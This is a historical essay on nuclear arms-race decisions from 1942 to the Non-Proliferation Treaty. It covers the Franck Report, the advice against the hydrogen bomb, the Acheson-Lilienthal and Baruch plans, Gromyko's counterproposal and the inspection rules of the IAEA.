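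His second case is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. The United States rushed to build its own and had about forty by 1961, when a new estimate put the Soviet number at four. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who worked on plans to counter the supposed Soviet lead, later wrote that he and his colleagues had made the world less safe by working obsessively on a threat that did not exist.

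One commenter on Belfield's essay replied that he was judging the scientists with hindsight. In 1942, it was possible that Hitler alone would have the bomb, and people who cannot rule out such a disaster have to weigh how bad it would be as well as how likely. Belfield accepted that the effort was arguably right on the information available. A shorter version of his argument, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), calls the scientists "surely right" to back the project in 1942. Ord agrees that racing was reasonable. Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so it had the industrial capacity. By April 1942, its physicists had shown that a reactor could multiply neutrons, three months before the Americans. Ord thinks Germany's main obstacle may have been a shortage of exceptional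 scientists.

The reply is convincing for 1942, but it does not excuse how little the Allies did to find out what the Germans were doing. Frisch and Peierls had listed signs to look for in 1940, yet Groves did not set up a group to gather intelligence on the German work until late 1943. Ord finds this puzzling, given how much effort the Allies put into sabotaging German heavy water. A spy who reported the German army's decision of December 1941 could have weakened the case for haste before the United States had spent most of the money.

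Belfield's lost decade is harder to accept. Britain had a programme before the United States committed itself, and Soviet intelligence had a summary of the MAUD report by September 1941. The MAUD committee's other argument would have held even with certainty about Germany. Another commenter objected that Belfield drew his lesson from two cases that point the same way and mentioned only in passing errors in the other direction, such as American estimates that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build a bomb. Belfield replied that he had meant to give a warning, not to show that people usually overestimate their rivals.

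In the summer of 1942 a few physicists also considered a reason to stop that was unrelated to the race. Teller thought the heat of an explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took this to Compton, who later recalled thinking it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. Further calculations persuaded the group that it could not happen. They were right, but because of wartime secrecy nobody outside the project checked their work. Ord compares these calculations with a later one at Los Alamos, for the 1954 Castle Bravo test. The hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute nothing.

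### Why work continued after the German threat faded

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. It had a source inside Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud. It could also follow Heisenberg's movements easily, and it saw no sign of factories on the necessary scale. Groves agreed in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but he would not consider the matter settled while any contrary evidence remained unexplained. Wellerstein notes a change in language between February 1944, when Stimson told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race, and June, when he told some of the same people that it *had been* in one.

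The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers, followed the Allied armies into Europe to look for German nuclear research. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from captured documents, laboratories and interviews that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves was not fully convinced until the following spring, when the Allies held the German scientists and their materials.

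The news changed little, because the project's leaders already had another target. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) quotes the minutes of a May 1943 meeting at which the project's Military Policy Committee favoured dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet. The committee reasoned that the Japanese would be less able than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". In March 1945 Groves told the undersecretary of war that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not the need to go ahead. He added that backing out would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

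Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, was the only scientist known to have left because of the news about Germany. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The remark shocked him, but he stayed. According to an obituary note in The New York Review of Books, James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him near the end of the year what Alsos had found at Strasbourg, and this convinced him to leave.

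When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, its chief of intelligence produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that its details were false. The security officers still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going. He agreed to say he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed on Christmas Eve 1944.

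Rotblat later wrote that the reason others most often gave him for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and planned to argue about its future afterwards. Others thought the work should stop but feared for their careers. He wrote that most were content to let someone else decide how to use what they made. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, said decades later that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

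Rotblat's resignation alone could not stop the project, and because he was ordered to keep silent, his reasons could not persuade anyone else. A group of senior physicists leaving together might have delayed the bomb, since some of them were very hard to replace, but there is no sign that any such group considered it.

### The Franck Report and the demonstration

The Chicago laboratory had solved most of its main technical problems by 1944, and its scientists had more time to think about the future. In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt about the long-term danger to American cities, and Einstein wrote to ask the president to see Szilard. Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then got an appointment with James Byrnes, whom Truman had chosen as his next secretary of state. Byrnes told him that possessing the bomb would make the Russians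 "more manageable" in Eastern Europe, and that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

The Interim Committee, which Stimson chaired, gave formal advice on the bomb. Byrnes sat on it with Bush, James Conant (the president of Harvard), the physicist Karl Compton and three others. A scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised the committee. On 1 June 1945 the committee agreed, on Byrnes's recommendation, that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible.

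Ten days later seven Chicago scientists under the physicist James Franck sent Stimson a report urging him to reconsider. They argued that if the United States attacked without warning, it would lose public support throughout the world, start an arms race and spoil the chance of an agreement to control such weapons. They proposed first showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place. Compton forwarded the report with a covering note that, in Byers's reading, was meant to weaken its effect.

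The Interim Committee had asked the panel to look for a demonstration that might persuade Japan to surrender. The panel considered several and answered on 16 June that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". In their memoirs, Compton and Byrnes recalled the practical objections to a demonstration: the bomb might fail, the Japanese might attack the aircraft, or they might move Allied prisoners to the site. The panel also wrote that its members had no special competence in the political and military questions. Yet they were the only scientists the committee had formally consulted, and it had already recommended using the bomb two weeks before they answered.

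Szilard later thought that the demonstration had never been the real issue. The petition he and 69 others signed on 17 July instead asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the terms in full, and to consider the arms race that might follow. It never reached Truman. Groves responded to the petition by taking action against Szilard and dismissing many of the signatories.

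Truman warned Japan in the Potsdam Declaration of 26 July but did not mention a new kind of weapon. The declaration repeated the demand for unconditional surrender, which Japan's leaders particularly objected to. The United States dropped the bombs as soon as they were ready. According to Ord, the Hiroshima bomb killed 140,000 people within five months, and the Nagasaki bomb killed about 60 percent as many.

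The main argument for using the bombs was that an invasion would kill more people, and many estimates at the time supported this. But the invasion was not due until 1 November, so the US government had time to try a clearer warning or better terms first. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered before that date even without the bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion, though historians still dispute this. Byers leans towards the physicist Patrick Blackett's view that the timing had more to do with power over the Soviet Union. Nobody with authority treated the use of the bombs as an open question. Some scientists did, but they had no right to be heard, and the few scientists whom officials consulted advised going ahead.

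### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test of August 1949, Teller, Lawrence and Lewis Strauss, one of the five AEC commissioners, pressed for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, though nobody yet had a design that would work. The AEC consulted its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. This time scientists had a formal channel to advise on whether to build a weapon at all.

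The eight members who met at the end of October put the chance of developing a hydrogen bomb within five years at better than even, but all eight advised against trying. They recommended making more fission bombs, including some for the battlefield, but objected to the hydrogen bomb because its power had no upper limit, so using it would mean killing civilians on a vast scale. Oppenheimer, Conant and four others wrote that the United States should never build one and could set an example by refusing. They thought the American stock of fission bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union went ahead anyway.

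Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed a separate statement calling the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They proposed that Truman declare it wrong to begin such a programme and invite other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon. They expected existing instruments to detect preparations that reached the stage of a test, so the pledge might work even without inspectors. Moscow could accept or refuse the offer, and Washington would have grounds to reconsider if Moscow cheated.

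The AEC commissioners voted three to two against an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but the decision belonged to Truman, who referred it to Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, and David Lilienthal of the AEC. The military chiefs and the leaders of the congressional atomic energy committee wanted the bomb. Of the three advisers, only Lilienthal had serious doubts. They met Truman for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, heard that they could, and said that the United States had no choice, although nobody had approached Moscow about a pledge not to build it.

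Most of the scientists who had objected kept working for the government's nuclear programme. Belfield notes in a reply to his readers that Ellsberg believed the only person who resigned over the hydrogen bomb was his own father, a factory designer. Like Rotblat, Ellsberg's father kept his reasons to himself.

### The proposal to delay the first test

In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design, and the AEC planned a full test for 1 November 1952. That year Acheson had appointed a panel on disarmament, with Oppenheimer as chairman and Bush among its members. It suggested postponing the test and seeking an agreement that no country would explode a hydrogen bomb. The United States could continue its research in the meantime. A country could not rely on such a weapon without testing it, and other countries could detect a test from far away, so an agreement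 would need no inspectors on Soviet soil. Bush also thought it wrong to hold the test three days before the election of a new president.

Senior officials rejected the idea in October. They doubted that Stalin would agree or keep his word, and did not want to give up a lead. The test went ahead on schedule and released the energy of 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 800 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

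### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

This time there was a real rival. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), which draws on Soviet sources, shows that the Soviet government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, more than a year before the American debate. Andrei Sakharov, a young Soviet physicist, soon proposed a design with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1953, with a yield of about 400 kilotons. Ord notes that most of the energy came from fission and that the first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955.

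Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the nuclear programme, would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and gone ahead either way. Sakharov later became a leading critic of the Soviet government, so he had little reason to defend Stalin. A simple American refusal to build the hydrogen bomb in 1950 would therefore almost certainly not have stopped the Soviet programme.

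Herbert York, a physicist who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1950s, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have delayed its hydrogen bomb. Two weeks after its hydrogen bomb test, the country exploded a pure fission bomb of 500 kilotons, more powerful than the Soviet device of 1953. It also had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. If the Soviets had tested first, York thought, the Americans could have caught up before the difference mattered. He also suspected that the American test had helped Soviet designers, who could have studied its fallout. Yuli Khariton, who directed the Soviet weapons laboratory, later denied that they had learned the design this way.

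The 1952 proposal is harder to dismiss than the refusal of 1949, because it would have required each side to give up only something the other could see. Stalin died four months after the American test. His successors let the test of Sakharov's bomb go ahead in August 1953, which suggests that they too would have been reluctant to stop. But they made that choice after the United States had tested its own bomb, so it does not show how they would have answered an offer made before the American test.

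## Plans for international ownership, 1944 to 1946

The offers to limit the hydrogen bomb came after a more ambitious effort had failed. Between 1944 and 1946, scientists and officials worked on "international control" of atomic energy, meaning binding international rules or international ownership. They started before anyone had a bomb and finished with an American plan and a Soviet plan, each of which required the other side to take the larger risk first.

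### Bohr's warning and the Hyde Park agreement

Few wartime officials thought about what would follow the bomb, according to *First Steps Toward International Control*, a history from the US Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark, did, and he took his worries to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August.

Niels Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating before the bomb was ready. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarises the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt in July 1944, which warned of a postwar arms race and called for a full exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security". Bohr did not explain how anyone would check compliance, who would hold the uranium or what would become of the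 American plants. His proposal was mainly about timing. The Soviet Union, still an ally, might be more willing to bargain if Washington told it about the bomb before the bomb could be used as a threat.

Churchill and Roosevelt turned Niels Bohr down at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, in September 1944. They agreed that the suggestion of informing the world, with a view to an international agreement, "is not accepted", and that Britain and the United States would keep working together after Japan's defeat. The text survives in the letter *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. When Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of what he had signed, so Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph of it.

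On 22 September Roosevelt called Bush to a meeting with Lord Cherwell (Frederick Lindemann), to whom Szilard had proposed a secrecy pact in 1935. Bush (1944) noted in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that the Supreme Court justice Felix Frankfurter had come to Roosevelt a few weeks earlier, very worried about how the project would be handled after the war. Roosevelt had apparently pretended not to know what Frankfurter was talking about.

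Bush and Conant disagreed with the policy of silence. On 30 September they advised Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. They proposed sharing scientific information with every country, keeping only manufacturing and military details secret, and letting an international organisation carry out inspections. Their estimate of four years was much more accurate than the twenty years Groves later gave the Senate. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush reports that Stimson agreed the idea needed exploring but was very pessimistic about reaching the President.

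### Stimson's direct approach to Moscow

In July 1945 Stimson still thought that sharing the bomb with the Soviet Union should wait until it gave its citizens more liberty. *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us*, which he wrote that month, traces the trouble between the United States and the Soviet Union to the difference between a free nation and one run by secret police. By September he had changed his mind, believing that the Soviets would resent any demand for internal reform and that relations with them were "virtually dominated by the problem of the atomic bomb".

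Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, dated 11 September, proposed a bargain among three countries. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three promised never to use one without unanimous consent. The three might also share later commercial benefits. The Quebec Agreement already gave Britain a say over the use of the bomb, and Stimson was in effect offering the Soviet Union the same.

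He conceded that this might help the Soviets get a bomb a little sooner. He thought it mattered less whether they took four years or twenty than whether they were willing partners when they succeeded. He warned that if the Americans negotiated with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more suspicious and work harder on a bomb.

Stimson put most weight on procedure. The proposal had to come from the United States, with British backing, and go straight to Moscow, because he expected the Soviets to ignore a conference full of small nations. France and China could join later, and the United Nations last. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts that Oppenheimer made much the same complaint after the negotiations had failed, faulting Washington for relying on UN meetings instead of dealing with the Soviet leadership.

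Stimson's memorandum did not provide for inspection. American bombs would stay on American soil, where the government could take them back, and nobody could check whether Soviet laboratories had stopped work. Stimson accepted that risk because he believed that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". His successor, Robert Patterson, supported him. In a memorandum that the State Department later published, Patterson noted that Stimson had not proposed giving anyone the secrets of bomb-making itself.

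### Bush's stages and the Moscow conference

In October James Byrnes, now secretary of state, told Patterson that he would urge Truman to procrastinate, and Bush found atomic policy "in a thoroughly chaotic condition", as OSTI records. The British and Canadian prime ministers then arranged to come to Washington, and a week before they met Truman, Byrnes asked Bush for a plan.

Bush proposed moving in stages, so that each side could test the other's good faith before it risked much. In the first stage, countries would open their research laboratories to foreign scientists, and a UN agency would spread scientific information. The UN would then begin inspections, and countries would gradually exchange knowledge about raw materials and plants. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

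In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves tentatively proposed what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. The country would keep making the explosive material but store it as metal bars instead of assembling it into weapons, and would invite inspectors to examine the bars once an inspection system existed. This ruled out a sudden attack, because turning the bars into weapons took time, but it also left the United States with everything it needed to reverse the policy.

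Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky of the State Department then drafted a looser version of Bush's scheme, in which countries could begin one stage before finishing the previous one. Byrnes took this version to a meeting with the British and Soviet foreign ministers in Moscow in December 1945.

The United States proposed only a UN commission to study the problem and make recommendations. A cable from London, *Addison to Commonwealth Government* (1945), shows that the United States wanted the commission to answer to the General Assembly, where every member had one vote. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted the commission but wanted it to answer to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Minutes that the State Department published show that Byrnes was already making concessions. He told Molotov that the commission's reports would go to the Security Council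 "in deference to the Soviet wish" and that the Council would decide what use to make of them.

The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946. It was separate from the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress set up later that year. Its members were the eleven countries then on the Security Council, plus Canada. The UN General Assembly's *Establishment of the UN Atomic Energy Commission* (1946) lists its tasks, which included eliminating atomic weapons and finding safeguards against violations. The Assembly also told it to work in separate stages, each of which had to succeed before the next began, as in Bush's plan before the State Department loosened the sequence.

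### Why inspection alone would fail

The United States needed a proposal for the new commission, so Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and the former War Department official John McCloy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Oppenheimer was the only physicist, and the other three were executives from General Electric, the chemical firm Monsanto and a telephone company.

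The five expected only to list alternatives. After seven weeks of visiting plants and arguing, they agreed on a plan, which the government published as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

Like most people, they had started with the idea of a treaty that would ban bombs but let each country run its own reactors under inspection. They concluded unanimously that this would not work, because most of the steps towards a bomb are also steps towards nuclear power. An inspector in a lawful plant would therefore have to find out what the owners intended to do with the product, or catch them taking small amounts of it.

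A single gaseous diffusion plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of scientists, engineers and probably students. Industrial companies would have to reveal their secrets to foreigners, which the consultants thought Americans would hate as much as anyone. Good scientists would not want the "dreary task" of looking for bad faith. The inspectors would also fall behind, because a country that meant to cheat would hide its new discoveries, and they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

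The consultants considered rivalry a more serious problem than any of these difficulties. If every country could lawfully mine uranium and make plutonium, each would compete for ore and build up plants in case the treaty collapsed. Each would see the others doing so and suspect them of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

### What the Atomic Development Authority would own

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run every mine and refinery as well as the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium. Countries would be forbidden to do any of this themselves, whatever their reasons. Any uranium mine that did not belong to the Authority would itself be a violation, so nobody would have to prove what the ore was for. The consultants called the opening of such a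 mine a "red light".

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of three problems: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235, or making those into a weapon. Research on atomic explosives also counted as dangerous. Only the proposed Atomic Development Authority would do it, so that no country could discover a new kind of bomb before the Authority knew it was possible. The Authority would also control thorium, in case some uranium was diverted and a country used it with thorium to make more explosive.

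Everything else would stay in national or private hands under licence, including radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors and even large power stations, as long as the reactors ran on material that the Authority leased in a form unfit for bombs. The Authority's scientists would visit these plants to advise on the engineering, and would notice anything amiss. If they suspected a site they had no right to enter, they could take their evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the country for access.

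Ownership would also have given the Authority's staff better work than policing. The consultants compared an agency that only carried out inspections to the squads that had enforced Prohibition, and hoped that people developing a new industry would be more capable and better informed.

The plan relied on experts' belief that rich uranium ore occurred only in special geological formations, so that surveyors could rule out much of the earth. Groves, who sat on Acheson's committee, had already judged that nobody could control all the world's uranium. The consultants' Authority would also have had a right to enter every country, which Groves's buyers lacked. The consultants thought that the whole effort from mine to bomb, on a threatening scale, "should be impossible to hide". American intelligence soon missed such an effort in the Soviet Union, but it had no right to enter the country. The claim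 was more plausible for an Authority with surveyors on the ground, at least while enrichment required enormous plants.

### A balance of plants, and a warning

The Authority would have no army to defend its property, so a country could seize a reactor on its own territory. The consultants built their plan around that possibility. They wanted the charter to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". If one country seized what lay within its borders, the others would know at once what it intended and could take over similar plants on their own territory. The Authority would also keep stocks small. The consultants expected the full plan to give great security against a surprise atomic attack, and hoped that the habit of cooperation might even help to end war.

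The Acheson-Lilienthal Report acknowledged that balancing atomic facilities among nations would require a large change from 1946, when the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford and the laboratory at Los Alamos were all in the United States. Other countries' only protection was American goodwill or a secret programme of their own.

Yet spreading the Authority's plants among countries would also have shortened the warning that one of them was making a bomb. Presenting the American plan to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch said that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while one that seized an Authority plant might need twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The scheme would have given several governments a plutonium works to seize and people nearby trained to run it. It would have been safer than open competition only if the other governments responded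 within those months.

### The hope of denaturing

The distinction between safe and dangerous reactors depended largely on the consultants' belief that the Authority could "denature" uranium-235 and plutonium. Mixing in another isotope of the same element would make the material unfit for bombs but still usable in reactors. Chemical methods could not remove the added isotope, so a country would need an isotope separation plant to do it. The Authority would generate about one kilowatt in making the fuel for each kilowatt from a safe reactor, so countries or companies could then own roughly half of all nuclear power.

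Newspapers made more of denaturing than the consultants had, and Groves called in twelve project scientists to review it. Their statement, in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), came out on 9 April, twelve days after the report. Two of the five consultants, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas of Monsanto, signed it. The scientists estimated that building a plant to reverse denaturing and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years, or months if the plant already existed. For some explosives, denaturing would only make the bomb weaker. They concluded that denaturing could help a system of control but could never be enough on its own.

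Uranium-235 can be denatured by diluting it with enough uranium-238, which makes it useless for a bomb until someone enriches it again. The weakness is that a hidden plant could do so quickly. Zaidi and Dafoe's statement that denaturing is not technically possible is therefore too sweeping for uranium. The real mistake was to think that plutonium could be reliably denatured. The obvious isotope to add was plutonium-240, and the Americans had already built an implosion bomb that worked in spite of it. Without reliable denaturing, the Authority would have had to keep the plutonium-burning power stations for itself or guard them closely, and far less of the industry would have remained in national hands.

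### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to represent the United States on the UN commission. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, as Zaidi and Dafoe put it. On 14 June 1946 he presented a plan that kept the Authority and most of its powers but changed four things.

The consultants had wanted early danger signals, leaving other countries to decide, "alone or in concert", how to respond. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, added a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" under the treaty itself. Countries would fix penalties in advance for five offences, including possessing a bomb, separating material for one and seizing the Authority's property. He also suggested holding individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg.

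Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto any penalty in the Security Council. Baruch wanted violations punished, so he insisted that no power be able to use its veto to protect a violator of this treaty. The consultants had suggested that the Council might oversee the Authority, which would have kept the Soviet veto in place. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless anyway, because the only real sanction against a great power with atomic bombs was war, and no Security Council vote could start or prevent one. If so, Baruch gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to reject his plan and gained very little by it.

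Baruch was vaguer about mining. The consultants' plan had the Authority own or lease the ore and do all the mining. Baruch put uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion", let the pattern of control depend on the deposit, and asked for as little interference as possible with existing private and state businesses. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as handing mining and refining to private industry, though the speech leaves room for private mines without requiring them. Either way, it weakened the "red light", because inspectors who found a company mining uranium would again have to ask whether it was obeying its licence.

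Baruch's last change set the point at which the United States would stop making bombs. The consultants had left this open, calling it a matter for negotiation and high policy. Baruch settled it in America's favour by deciding that manufacture would stop only when the whole system was in effective operation and the punishments were in place. Critics often also blame him for making the Soviet Union reveal its uranium first, and Zaidi and Dafoe count this among his changes, but the consultants had already made control of raw materials "the first job" of the Authority.

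### Gromyko's plan

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June with the three-page *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). It reversed the order of the American plan. Countries would first promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect.

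He proposed a treaty, to be followed by two UN committees, one to exchange scientific information and one to see that countries kept the agreement. Both would be under the Security Council, whose permanent members would keep their veto. The plan included no Authority and no international ownership. Breaking the treaty would be a crime against humanity, but each country would punish its own offenders under its own laws, so a government that secretly built a bomb would have been responsible for prosecuting itself.

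Gromyko tried to answer that objection. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a private meeting on 31 July that the Security Council would act against violators and could impose sanctions. He also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since only cooperation among nations could guarantee control. The consultants had also doubted that inspection alone could work and had proposed ownership instead, but Gromyko proposed no alternative to inspection.

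### The problem of stages

A staged bargain holds only while each side expects to gain more from the remaining stages than from stopping and keeping what it has. The table applies this test to both plans. Neither text set a full timetable, so the American rows combine Baruch's terms with the order that Barnard and colleagues laid out.

| Stage | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up | What each side learns |
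|---|---|---|---|
| American plan: talks at the UN | Some secret theory | Nothing | Moscow learns facts that might save a determined programme up to a year |
| American plan: the Authority surveys and takes over uranium | Control of its ore, and most remaining scientific secrets | Control of its ore, and the right to keep foreign surveyors out | Washington learns where Soviet uranium is; Moscow learns more American science |
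| American plan: the Authority takes over plants | Oak Ridge, Hanford and the skill to run them | Any plants of its own and the right to build more | Moscow learns how to produce fissile material; Washington learns how far Soviet work has gone |
| American plan: full operation | Bomb-making, its finished bombs and its monopoly | Nothing further | The Authority learns how to build a bomb |
| Soviet plan: the treaty takes effect | The right to make or use bombs | The same right, before it has a bomb | Neither side learns anything it can check |
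| Soviet plan: within three months | All its bombs | Nothing, since it has none | Washington learns nothing about Soviet work |
| Soviet plan: the two committees begin | More scientific information | Its own information, while it keeps a veto over penalties | Moscow learns American science; Washington learns what the committee can establish |

If the American plan had broken down after the survey, the United States would still have had its bombs and plants, and would have known where the Soviet Union got its uranium, which U.S. intelligence services badly wanted to know. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could leave early and lose almost nothing. The consultants openly assured Americans that if the effort collapsed at any point, their country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

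The Soviet Union's main protection was secrecy about its mines, laboratories and plants, which it could not restore once foreigners had seen them. The United States, by contrast, would give up its weapons last, and until then it could resume full production at any time. It would share theoretical knowledge early, but this was worth less to Moscow than Washington supposed, because Fuchs and Hall had already passed on the design of the Nagasaki bomb.

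The Soviet plan was equally one-sided, but in the Soviet Union's favour. If it had broken down after three months, the United States would have had no bombs, while the Soviet programme could have continued in secret. The Americans would have kept their plants and could have built new bombs, but they would have given up their lead in finished weapons in return for a promise. Historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite believe that the Soviet government never expected the United States to accept and made the offer largely for propaganda. By the middle of 1946, they add, the American government had also lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for the same reason.

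Bush's idea of using bars of metal was closer to an even exchange than either plan. Early in the process, it would have made an American attack slower, and it would have required a sacrifice the United States could accept. Baruch did not take up the idea.

### The vote of 30 December 1946

The commission argued through the summer and autumn without narrowing the disagreement. In November it decided to report to the Security Council before the end of the year. By then most members had accepted the American view that a ban on atomic weapons must be part of a wider treaty on control. Gromyko set out the draft conclusions in a telegram of 19 December, including one that a ban alone could not protect countries that obeyed it (Wilson Center, 1946).

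The Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) described the final meeting, held on 30 December, in a cable that evening. Gromyko objected that the report did not place the control system within the Security Council, that limiting the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and that a ban on the weapons should come first. He asked the members to go through the American proposals again item by item. After six months of talks, the Australians found this "hard to understand". Poland stalled, and Australia suggested that the Soviet Union and Poland abstain and list the passages they disliked. After lunch the United States pressed for a vote. Ten members approved the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

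This vote took place in the commission, although Zaidi and Dafoe's summary places it in the Security Council. The Council received the report in a letter dated the following day and had it on the agenda for 14 February 1947, as the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) shows. The difference matters because ten votes in the commission could only produce a recommendation, and anything further needed the Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

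## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspection

After the vote of December 1946, governments never again came close to placing the world's uranium under one international owner. The system they eventually adopted was weaker. Countries keep their own reactors and enrichment plants, promise not to make bombs with them and let inspectors check. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had considered and rejected much the same idea.

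### Atoms for Peace and the founding of the IAEA

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a modest plan to the UN General Assembly, in the speech that gave Atoms for Peace its name. The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries would give some of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would guard it and distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. Eisenhower pointed out that the plan could start without a worldwide system of inspection. In his diary he noted another advantage, which was that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

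The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, but it never became a large bank of nuclear material because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. It turned instead to technical help and inspection. Its first inspection rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors, and it extended them to larger ones in 1964. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA calls these early agreements "item-specific" because inspectors check only the fuel and equipment that the agreement lists. A country could therefore run an unlisted plant nearby without inspection.

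Meanwhile, the suppliers were exporting material that could be used in nuclear weapons. By 1993 the United States had exported almost 26 tonnes of highly enriched uranium for research reactors, and about 17.5 tonnes of it were still abroad. Most of that was in Western Europe, but 6 kg was in Iran.

The IAEA still both promotes and polices nuclear energy, much as the American AEC once did at home. Defenders of this dual role argue that fewer countries would have accepted inspectors without the agency's technical help, and that giving the help shows the agency what a country's engineers can do. The second argument works only if the staff who provide the help share what they learn with the inspectors.

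### What the treaty requires

Five countries had tested bombs by the end of 1964, and the United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of a treaty to stop others from following. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It defines a "nuclear-weapon state" as any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states.

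Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states from giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and from helping a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. NATO governments hold that American bombs stationed in Europe comply with this rule because American troops keep custody of them.

Under Article II, the other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and not to seek help in making them. The article does not define when preparation becomes manufacture. A member may enrich uranium to any level or stockpile plutonium, provided it declares the material and lets inspectors check it.

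Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to sign an agreement with the IAEA covering all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, not just listed items. A notable gap in the standard agreement lets a country withdraw material from inspection to fuel a submarine reactor, after making an arrangement with the IAEA. The gap exists because the treaty bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy.

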